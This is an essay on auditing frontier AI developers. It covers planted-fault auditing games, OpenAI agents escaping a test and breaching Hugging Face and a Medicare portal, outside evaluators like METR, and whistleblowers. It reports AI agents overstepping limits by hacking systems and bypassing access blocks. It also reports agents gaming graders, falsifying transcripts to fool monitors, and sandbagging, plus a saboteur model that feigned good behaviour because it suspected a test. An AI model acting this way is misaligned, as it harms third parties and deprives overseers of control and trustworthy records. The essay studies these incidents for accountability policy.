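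Even an auditor who suspects the truth may be unable to prove it. Taylor and colleagues required their team to back each accusation with evidence that a referee could follow, and the team found its more promising tool hard to explain. If the models had come from a real company, the team's three false accusations would have given the company good reason to ignore the true one. Auditors may also be short of time. The team had 240 person-hours, while outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release, as Dave Kasten, head of policy at the nonprofit Palisade Research, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

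### Planted aims, natural faults and tests

These success rates come from few people and few kinds of model. Four human teams played Anthropic's first game and one played the Institute's. The models in AuditBench's main results and both of the Institute's sandbaggers derive from the same published model, Llama 3.3 70B.

A planted aim may also be easier to find than one that arises by itself. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that this kind of narrow training changes a small and fairly readable part of a model, while a natural fault might be spread more widely. In some cases, though, a planted aim could be harder to find. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to underperform, and they suspect that a model that had to reason its way to sandbagging might be easier to catch, unless it also adapted to resist the auditors.

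*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) examines behaviour that nobody had planted. The researchers collected thousands of surprising responses and edited the prompts to see what had caused them. In one case, misleading names in the code led a model to make a coding error. The researchers then asked an AI agent to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour, with and without tools that read the model's internal activity. They chose three tools that had helped in earlier games on specially trained models, but none improved the predictions. Most of the behaviours were simple, and the tools might do better on subtler ones, but the result is a reason to doubt that success in the games will carry over to real models.

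Models also increasingly recognise tests, which makes auditing harder. One of Anthropic's saboteur models faced a fake emergency in which an employee ordered it to release another model without permission. It refused, after considering in its written reasoning that the situation might be a test and that refusing could earn it trust and more freedom for real sabotage later. An auditor who saw only the refusal would have counted it as good behaviour.

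OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam wrote in a statement quoted by NPR that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in settings where models believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, however, told NPR there is now fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks to serve any long-term goal.

More realistic tests would help. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* (2026) describes work on measuring how easily test conversations can be told apart from real ones, and on giving the auditor real material from deployment. Outsiders would need the developer to supply that material. For example, Anthropic's saboteur models misbehaved mostly in the company's internal work, and Treutlein and colleagues concluded that these models would be hard to tell from harmless ones without data from that kind of work.

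### Concealment and shared ignorance

Often the developer doesn't know its model's faults either. Karvonen and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, write that the true causes of a model's behaviour are usually unknown. Anthropic uses similar tools for some of the explanations in its system cards, and the researchers advise treating causal claims based on such tools as only suggestive. NPR reports that AI companies consider the science of evaluation far from sufficient, after several incidents in which their systems behaved unexpectedly.

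Disclosure can only give the public what the developer knows. If a developer has found a hidden aim and kept quiet, an enforced duty to publish would help. If nobody has found the aim, the public needs better research and more searching. Some cases fall in between. In the sabotage game, Anthropic's own files contained the evidence against two models, but the automated summary missed it. A company that relied on the summary would not have known about evidence it already had.

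A law that punished developers only for hiding known faults would give them a reason not to look for faults. A developer's decision not to test for one, as with sycophancy in GPT-4o, is a hidden action that can leave the developer knowing almost as little about the fault as the public does.

An auditor needs to know what the developer looked for, what it found and what it did next to judge whether its ignorance of a fault was honest or convenient. That information is in test plans, internal results and correspondence. An auditor who has the weights but not those records might find the fault but could not tell whether the developer knew about it.

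## The Hugging Face break-in and what the public was told

Outsiders seldom see the records that show when a developer learned of a fault and what it did next. Some of OpenAI's records became public in the summer of 2026. On 8 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their closed test environment and reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, and on 26 August both OpenAI and a team of outside investigators published reports.

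### What OpenAI knew, and when

Hugging Face detected the break-in itself. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company attributed the break-in to an autonomous AI system and said it did not yet know which model powered the system. It also said it had reported the attack to law enforcement.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged odd activity inside OpenAI's research network. A day later, staff searching files that the AI agents had stored on another company's service found login credentials for Hugging Face. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them and said it had come across the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

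According to these dates from OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI discovered its part in the break-in nine days after it started and disclosed it publicly a day later. People familiar with the investigation gave reporters a similar account. According to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, OpenAI noticed nothing until well after Hugging Face had contained the threat.

The technical report also lists much earlier warnings. Around 26 May, an OpenAI team saw an AI agent using a message board that agents had improvised inside a shared software service, and also saw forbidden internet access. On 27 June an alarm went off, and responders traced the activity to a hacking test whose agents were using such a board. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, after the agents' traffic had crashed the service, responders found signs that someone had taken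 administrator-level control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, and testing resumed on 7 July, four days before the break-in.

According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about the message board or what it meant, although other staff had seen it in use nearly six weeks earlier. Jensen and Meckling's warning against treating a firm as a person applies here. A law that requires a developer to report what it knows would therefore have to specify whose knowledge counts.

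OpenAI also had automated monitors that could have caught the problem. They read the AI agents' written reasoning during much of training but not during these tests, and nobody outside the company could have known that. OpenAI estimates in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in.

The public learned little of this in July. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) published an announcement titled *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation*. OpenAI admitted that its models had carried out the attack and that Hugging Face had stopped it. It gave no dates for its own discovery of the attack, left out the warnings of May and June, and spent several paragraphs on how useful such models could be to defenders. Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert, called the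 statement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second" in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*.

Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face then published a 23-page account with contributions from OpenAI, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its own post and promised more after an internal review. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, complained in SBS News' *'Literally terrifying'* that "we're relying on the goodwill of OpenAI to tell us what's happening".

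### What the investigators could see

On 29 July OpenAI agreed to an investigation by Redwood Research and METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI. Two people from METR and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They set out the terms in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

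OpenAI had planned on two days, but invited the team back for extra visits after it raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data. On the first two days, the investigators worked from about 285 transcripts, each a record of one AI agent's actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third, they received 1,196 transcripts, including some they already had, chosen by a simple search for any AI agent that had used the main message board. They also received more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. To check for gaps, they took a random sample of messages and looked for the transcripts of the AI agents that had written them. They concluded that they had a bit over 90% of the AI agents' activity on the board, an estimate that auditors who depend on the audited company for evidence can rarely make.

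The terms were still restrictive. The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July and seven agreed questions, nearly all about what the AI agents did and why. It left out the events of May, the AI agents' later attack on OpenAI's own network, the safeguards, and how well OpenAI had investigated and responded. The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or query the main model involved, an internal research model that OpenAI had locked away. OpenAI could delete any non-public information from their report except the general terms of the engagement. It let them quote thirty excerpts of the AI agents' reasoning, so they paraphrased others. It also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model. METR states on the report's first page that OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions.

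METR took no fee, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models and estimates that its team used about $400,000 worth. The team needed this access mainly to do the work, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens and three people could not have read them in six days. However, the model they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, was one of the two that had taken part in the attack. The investigators found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the AI agent whose transcript it was reading, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

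Money was probably not the main pressure on the team anyway. METR needs developers to keep cooperating with it. In a footnote, the investigators admit they knew that their report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some judgement calls in the drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. It's hard to see how any investigator who hopes for another invitation could ignore this. (OpenAI later dismissed the employee who had been the team's technical contact, for reasons that are in dispute, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.)

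### What the two reports added

METR's count changed the public's understanding of the attack most. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that people had believed one or two AI agents attacked Hugging Face. METR found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and about 700 of those had joined the attack. OpenAI's summary from the same day gives no total.

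OpenAI and METR also described the motive differently. In July OpenAI wrote that its models were seeking the answers to their test, and in August it still called looking up solutions a primary driver. METR concluded that the AI agents were mainly trying to find out how the test would be marked. Many had already worked out the required answer by a shortcut. Their reasoning shows that they expected a checker, which did not exist, to read their transcripts and disqualify them for the shortcut, so they looked for a way to fool it.

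OpenAI's account includes this too, so the disagreement is mostly about emphasis. METR's evidence is also less clear-cut than its headline. An AI system sorted the reasoning of 100 AI agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It found that 97 showed an interest in the marking system and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts, but the investigators had no time to check these results carefully. The emphasis still matters because it affects the choice of remedy. A developer can address theft of answers by hiding them better, but agents that are working out how to deceive whoever checks on them are harder to deal with.

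METR also reported that the AI agents had developed ways to falsify the record of their own actions, so that a transcript would show one command while the computer ran another. OpenAI's summary leaves this out. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained faked commands. All the cases the team found were small trials, but it could not rule out subtler ones. This is a problem for monitoring in general, because auditors normally rely on transcripts.

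OpenAI's summary quotes several AI agents that refused to take part, but according to METR's figures, more than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board joined the attack. A search of all the transcripts found a handful of agents that considered alerting a human and none that tried.

However, the public depends almost entirely on OpenAI for information about how people at the company acted. METR's terms excluded their conduct, and outsiders investigated the AI agents instead. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the 27 June decision to let the test continue, which embarrassed the company and which outsiders would have struggled to discover. But OpenAI was still left to describe the hidden action that matters most to the public: how carefully it ran its tests and responded to alarms.

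### The Medicare portal

The attack on Hugging Face led OpenAI to review its records, and it found an earlier incident in Australia. On 18 June, an AI agent researching public spending on medicines got past repeated access blocks on a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance system. The agent opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal server, according to the official account summarised in the AI Incident Database's *Services Australia*. OpenAI said the agent had not reached any personal health records.

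The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* reports that OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September by emailing a publicly listed address. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made it public later that month. On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
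|---|---|---|
| AI agents gained access | 11–13 July | 18 June |
| OpenAI discovered its role | 20 July, after 9 days | August, after 44 to 74 days |
| OpenAI told the victim | 20 July, the same day | 10 September, 10 to 40 days later |
| Total from access to notice | 9 days | 84 days |
| The public first heard | 16 July, from Hugging Face | Late September, from the prime minister |

On 24 July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's electronic intelligence agency, published a notice about the risks that the Hugging Face attack had revealed. An OpenAI system had entered an Australian government portal 36 days before the notice, but the government did not learn of it until 48 days after the notice.

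Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to those affected. This reason has some merit. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports the company's estimate that it has around 50 petabytes of data to review, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. METR's experience also shows that a first look can mislead. Its team substantially revised its report after each return visit, and until the third it had mistaken the name of a leading AI agent for that of a project phase.

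These are good reasons to take time over an explanation, but a warning requires much less information. Services Australia, which operates Medicare, could have checked its logs and closed the gap knowing only the date and the portal. Hugging Face went public three days after shutting the intruders out, before it knew whose they were. OpenAI itself had reported a security flaw to the maker of its software service on 6 July, the day after it investigated the outage. Kwon conceded the point, saying that OpenAI had learned to inform people even with partial information and that it now notifies them immediately. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show delays in Canberra as well.

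Other developers have had similar accidents. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's first admission and three to four months after the earliest break-in, about as long as Australians waited to hear about the Medicare portal. Some incidents were revealed by an outside evaluator, METR, instead of the developers. The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens across all the major AI companies, and that METR wants developers to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst.

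### What silence would have cost

Suppose a developer discovers that its AI agents have broken into someone's computers. Disclosing the break-in will cost it *D* in lost business, compensation and closer scrutiny. If it doesn't disclose, the truth comes out anyway with probability *p*, and it then pays a larger amount, *C*, because it also hid the facts. A developer that cares only about money will disclose if *D* is less than *p* × *C*. If disclosure costs $20 million and exposure costs $100 million, it will disclose when the chance of exposure is above 20%.

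Hugging Face had recorded more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions, called in law enforcement and forensic specialists, and found the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence. Suppose this made exposure 90% likely, and exposure would have cost OpenAI $100 million. Silence would then have cost $90 million on average, and disclosure was the obvious choice. Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not sent its email. If the chance of exposure there was 5%, silence would have cost only $5 million on average, and a purely selfish developer would have kept quiet.

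OpenAI disclosed both, so something besides this calculation must have mattered. Its staff may simply have believed that the Australians had a right to know. But disclosure was also in OpenAI's own interest because it had many incidents to report. It has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. If it had concealed 100 break-ins, each with an independent 5% chance of coming out, the chance of at least one coming out would have been 99.4%, and reporters and legislators would then have asked about the rest. By this logic, the developer most tempted to stay silent is one with a single incident that the victim didn't notice.

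The calculation may explain the timing better. Each day OpenAI waited in July brought a risk that Hugging Face would name it first, and OpenAI went public within a day of making the connection. Waiting in August and September carried little such risk, but it left the Australian government without information it needed to protect its systems. This pattern is only suggestive, because the two cases differ in other ways. OpenAI was already talking to Hugging Face about the stolen credentials, and by August it was sifting through a large number of incidents.

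Prompt disclosure seems to have earned OpenAI some goodwill. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised its cooperation. But disclosure also had drawbacks for OpenAI. Within days, Delangue was asking it for "radical transparency" and $100 million in computing power for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, and OpenAI later paused some of its training. In Australia, the chair of the parliamentary committee called the Medicare breach "utterly unacceptable". The government set up a taskforce and is considering whether OpenAI broke the law and whether to make companies report such incidents, a duty that Kwon said OpenAI would welcome.

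If the public punishes every developer that admits to an accident, *D* rises and more accidents stay secret. It does better to punish lateness and concealment, which raises *C*, and a legal deadline for reporting is one way to do that. But penalties alone have a limited effect when the victim can't detect the harm. If disclosure costs $20 million and the chance of exposure is 5%, concealment stops paying only if exposure costs at least $400 million. If better logs, inspectors or employees who speak out raised that chance to 50%, $40 million would be enough.

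## Outside evaluators and who pays them

METR could investigate the Hugging Face attack only because OpenAI invited it in afterwards. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to a more lasting arrangement, in which outside "embedded evaluators" would work inside the company with roughly an employee's access, observe training and talk to staff. Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic acknowledged that nobody had yet settled what such evaluators should see, how they should report or who should fund them.

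### What the companies agreed to

Anthropic began with Accenture, a consulting firm whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. On 15 October it announced much more generous terms for METR, as NDTV reported in *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

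Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers published because they feared leaking trade secrets. The difficulty is real, because the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger, as would be the case with a new training method that makes models improve much faster.

METR is the only evaluator on the highest of Anthropic's three tiers. On the middle tier, evaluators see less but can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit on the lowest tier, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs permission to publish.

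OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research has a team of six there for four months, studying whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, the stage of training that rewards successful attempts at a task. Transluce has six weeks to assess OpenAI's alignment tests, and it can't publicly share its results for models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire analyses what happens inside the models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

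In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes these projects but argues that they fall far short of Altman's pledge. The engagements are short, the evaluators can't read the company's internal chat, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling the voluntary White House accord that the large developers signed in September, and doesn't mention Altman's pledge. It concedes in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey of misalignment. The scope of a second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, had not yet been agreed.

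Under one of its terms, Apollo can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can still tell the public that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits Apollo's conclusions.

### Findings without their evidence

The right to redact made a large difference on 5 November, when METR published its findings on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This work had begun before the September promises. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on it, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between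 March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised the staff. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states at the top that Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the supporting evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining the speed-up would show rivals how to go faster too, which would worsen the risk that METR was worried about. This argument is reasonable, but a company that cared only about its lead would also make it, and would want to remove much the same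 material.

METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted its report and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are, but they have to trust METR about what was left out.

The number of redactions is a poor measure of an evaluator's independence. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to veto this earlier review altogether but removed nothing. The reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal version of its risk report and called their review relatively lightweight. The November team had seen far more, so there was far more that Anthropic could remove.

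### A small evaluator and two very large companies

METR is the best-known evaluator of frontier models, and it is much smaller than the companies it examines. It had 20 employees in 2024, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, and its website now lists 25 technical staff. In its *November 2025 progress report*, METR said that each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million very well in 2026. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion on AI safety over five years. Anthropic's share averages at least $200 million a year, enough to fund forty such lines of work. METR is limited by hiring as well as money, and has struggled to find enough researchers, according to its chief executive, Beth Barnes, in Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*.

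METR relies mainly on donations. Its supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at the TED conference organisation), foundations such as Schmidt Sciences and Pew, individuals at the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. It accepts free use of AI companies' models but takes no money from the companies, and it refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. An earlier post by Barnes described a looser rule, under which METR refused donations only from senior decision-makers at the companies and kept donations from other employees below half of its funding.

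Other evaluators have closer ties to the companies. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two have run a joint business group since December 2025. Several evaluators have published an open letter arguing that no one who does other significant business with a developer should serve as its embedded evaluator. Mowshowitz, citing a report in The Information, writes that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's refusal is to its credit, but an evaluator that hopes to be bought has a reason to avoid annoying the buyer.

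### The agency problem one level down

An outside evaluator is supposed to check on the developer as the public's agent. The public can't see how hard the evaluator looked or what it left out, so it has the same principal-agent problem with the evaluator as with the developer. If the developer also selects the evaluator, pays it or decides whether to invite it back, the developer becomes a second principal, with more power over the evaluator's future than the public has.

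Suppose an evaluator earns $2 million a year from a developer and finds a serious fault. It expects that reporting the fault would cut its chance of another year's contract from 90% to 50%, an expected loss of $800,000. If a second team rechecks one audit in ten, always spots a cover-up, and gets the evaluator barred from auditing, the threat outweighs that loss only if the evaluator's right to work is worth at least $8 million. If a lottery picks next year's evaluator regardless of this year's report, reporting the fault costs the evaluator no future income, and the recheck only has to guard against laziness and bribes.

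METR has no fee to lose, but it depends on developers for access. Its record suggests that this dependence has not stopped it from criticising them. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risks from automated research and wrote that the assessment did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic gave it deeper access afterwards. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. It also found that Anthropic's public report understated how much research was speeding up, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. A captured evaluator would have softened these findings. But they are weak evidence of how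 an ordinary commercial auditor would behave, because they come from one unusually independent organisation's reviews of one developer.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on ordinary auditors comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), a study of factories in India by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan. The state of Gujarat required highly polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measured emissions and reported to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

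For two years, the researchers worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly placed about half of the factories in the new system and left the rest in the old one. The new system changed several things at once:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, so a factory could not shop for a lenient one.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
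- Independent engineers returned to a random sample of factories to repeat the auditors' measurements, which the researchers called back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The researchers also had engineers repeat measurements at factories in the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these factories exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, but the engineers found that 59% did. Many of the reported readings were just below the legal limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a reading that should have failed. The same audit firms behaved differently under the two systems, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

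The factories then cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between factories, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. The regulator could already fine factories or shut them down, so once auditors began telling the truth, the worst polluters had good reason to clean up.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each one contributed. Paying auditors centrally might have achieved very little if factories had still chosen them.

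### What carries over to AI

Central payment would be the easiest part to copy. A levy of $10 million a year on each of five developers would pay for ten lines of work of the size METR described. The money would still come from the companies, but that matters less than whether they can withhold it. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks. American national banks pay for much of their supervision through compulsory fees, but they can't choose their examiners or stop paying after a bad report. Anthropic, by contrast, chose METR and could decline to renew the arrangement.

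Random assignment is harder for frontier AI than it was in Gujarat, which had many factories and many auditors who did roughly the same job. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and the evaluators have different skills. SecureBio knows biology, while Goodfire specialises in the inner workings of models, so a lottery could easily send the wrong experts. A public body could instead choose a qualified evaluator for each job and rotate evaluators every few years. Evaluators would lose some knowledge of each company when they moved on, but they would have less reason to please it.

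Back-checks need something stable to measure. An engineer can put a second probe in the same chimney, and the law limits how much smoke it may emit. AI has few agreed limits of that kind, and two competent teams can disagree about how dangerous the same model is. Developers also keep changing their models. But a developer could preserve the model version, transcripts and training records that an evaluator used, so that a second team could repeat part of the work. This would catch invented or very careless results, though not every error of judgement.

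The auditing games suggest another kind of back-check. A regulator could ask a developer to train a few models with planted faults and mix them with the real ones, without telling the evaluator which were which. An evaluator that missed most of the planted faults would have been careless, incompetent or short of access, and the public would know to put little trust in its clean reports. Finding the planted faults would be weaker evidence of the evaluator's reliability, since natural faults may be harder to find.

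The comparison is least encouraging on access. Gujarat's auditors needed little more than access to the chimney, which the law gave them. An AI developer can still refuse access, and then even an honest evaluator that the developer neither chose nor paid would learn little.

### Proposed rules for auditors

The 2025 version of California's AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would publish their details and take complaints about misconduct. The bill would set conditions for audits that other state laws require, but would not itself require anyone to undergo an audit.

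California's SB 813, as Jerry McNerney proposed it in 2025, would have the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models, and certified developers would gain some protection from lawsuits. Developers could choose which approved organisation to approach. This recreates part of the old Gujarat system, because an organisation known for strictness might attract few customers. The attorney general could withdraw approval from a lax organisation, but only after discovering that it was lax.

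| Arrangement | Who selects the evaluator | Who pays | Who receives the findings | What follows a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The factory | The factory | The regulator | The regulator can fine or close the factory |
| Gujarat, experiment | A lottery | A central fund | The regulator | The same |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic, with METR's consent | METR's donors; Anthropic supplies access | Anthropic and, after redactions, the public | Anthropic decides |
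| AB 1405 (2025) | The audited company, from enrolled auditors | Normally the audited company | The audited company | Depends on the law that required the audit |
| SB 813 (2025) | The developer, from approved organisations | Probably the developer | The certifying organisation, which reports to the state | The developer may lose its certificate and its legal protection |

Anthropic has backed laws that require developers to disclose more, including Illinois's SB 315. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for rules that go beyond disclosure. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he wants qualified third parties to run mandatory tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. Under his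 proposal, a government agency could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, or withdraw one already on sale. He compares this to aviation, where an aircraft must pass technical inspections before it carries passengers.

### Findings that nobody has to act on

The choice of auditor may hardly matter if the developer can ignore the result. None of the evaluators at Anthropic or OpenAI can stop a release. When METR found that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own warning threshold, McCandlish answered that the company would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks. A developer might even benefit by advertising that it had let evaluators in, then carrying on as before.

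A second experiment in Gujarat supports the sceptic. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), the same four economists doubled the rate at which the state inspected some factories, but compliance improved only slightly, which they attributed mainly to poor targeting. The extra inspections were assigned at random, so many went to factories that were unlikely to be penalised, whereas the regulator's own inspectors were better at finding the extreme violators it actually punished.

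But a finding can have consequences even if the evaluator has no powers. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR's reports appeared, and investors could read them. Legislators can use such findings to decide what to require, and courts may ask what a developer did after an evaluator warned it. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that many readers of METR's November report concluded that AI research could accelerate sooner than they had thought. These pressures are slow and uncertain, so if a model could cause serious harm within days of its release, the public would need someone who can stop it, as Amodei recognises in his proposal.

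Giving evaluators or an agency that power would give developers more reason to capture them. This can happen without bribes, through evaluators' ties to developers. Barnes used to work at OpenAI, and few people can judge frontier models without having worked alongside those who build them. Embedded evaluators also share offices with the staff they assess, and over months they may come to see the company's problems as its staff do. Some will hope for a job there.

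Keeping evaluators outside would avoid some of this, but they would see much less. It seems better to let them in and limit what they can gain from being agreeable. Fixed terms would help, as would a waiting period before evaluators can join a company they have assessed, and a second team to recheck some of their work. METR already removes two temptations by refusing company money and donations from developers' employees. But developers still choose which evaluators get in, and that is the feature of the old Gujarat system that most needs to change.

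## Employees who warned the public, 2024 to 2026

A developer can choose its outside evaluators, but it needs employees to build a model, and some of them see everything an evaluator might ask for. They use models months before release, read test results that the developer leaves out of its system cards, and attend meetings where colleagues argue unsuccessfully for a delay. The developer already pays these employees, so the public gets this monitoring for free whenever one of them speaks up.

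Two OpenAI employees saw a weakness behind the Hugging Face break-in months before it happened. They emailed top executives to say the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of a New York Times report. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees say OpenAI added no further security measures. OpenAI says it takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for them.

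The warning was sound, since OpenAI later estimated that better monitors would have caught the break-in more than a day earlier. But the two employees had warned their executives, and the public learned of the emails only after the break-in.

### Who exposes corporate fraud

Research suggests that employees expose more corporate fraud than some of the people whose job is to look for it. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied who brought to light 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, journalists and industry regulators 13% each, auditors 10%, and the stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), 7%.

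Financial rewards made a large difference to whether employees exposed fraud. Under the False Claims Act, someone who reveals that a company has defrauded the US government can receive a share of what the government recovers. This applies to much of healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, compared with 14% in other industries. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person said the company had responded by firing them, pushing them out or giving them a very different job.

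These figures probably overstate how well employees would expose dangerous AI. The study could count only frauds that somebody eventually exposed, and a fraud leaves false financial records that a court can examine. An AI researcher who fears a model will escape its developer's control is often making a forecast, which nobody can check in the same way.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. The public therefore could not tell from former employees' silence whether they were worried, because contented and worried people had the same reason to keep quiet.

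Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in spring 2024, refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement. His refusal put nearly $2 million of his equity at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). After the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the agreements in Vox, OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's earned equity and would not do so, and it released former staff from the agreements. This change came from press coverage, as the law offered very little protection (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

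His refusal was also good evidence that his worry about AI was sincere, though he could still have been wrong about the danger. Few people would risk nearly $2 million to be free to voice such a worry.

### From thirteen signatures to 1,386

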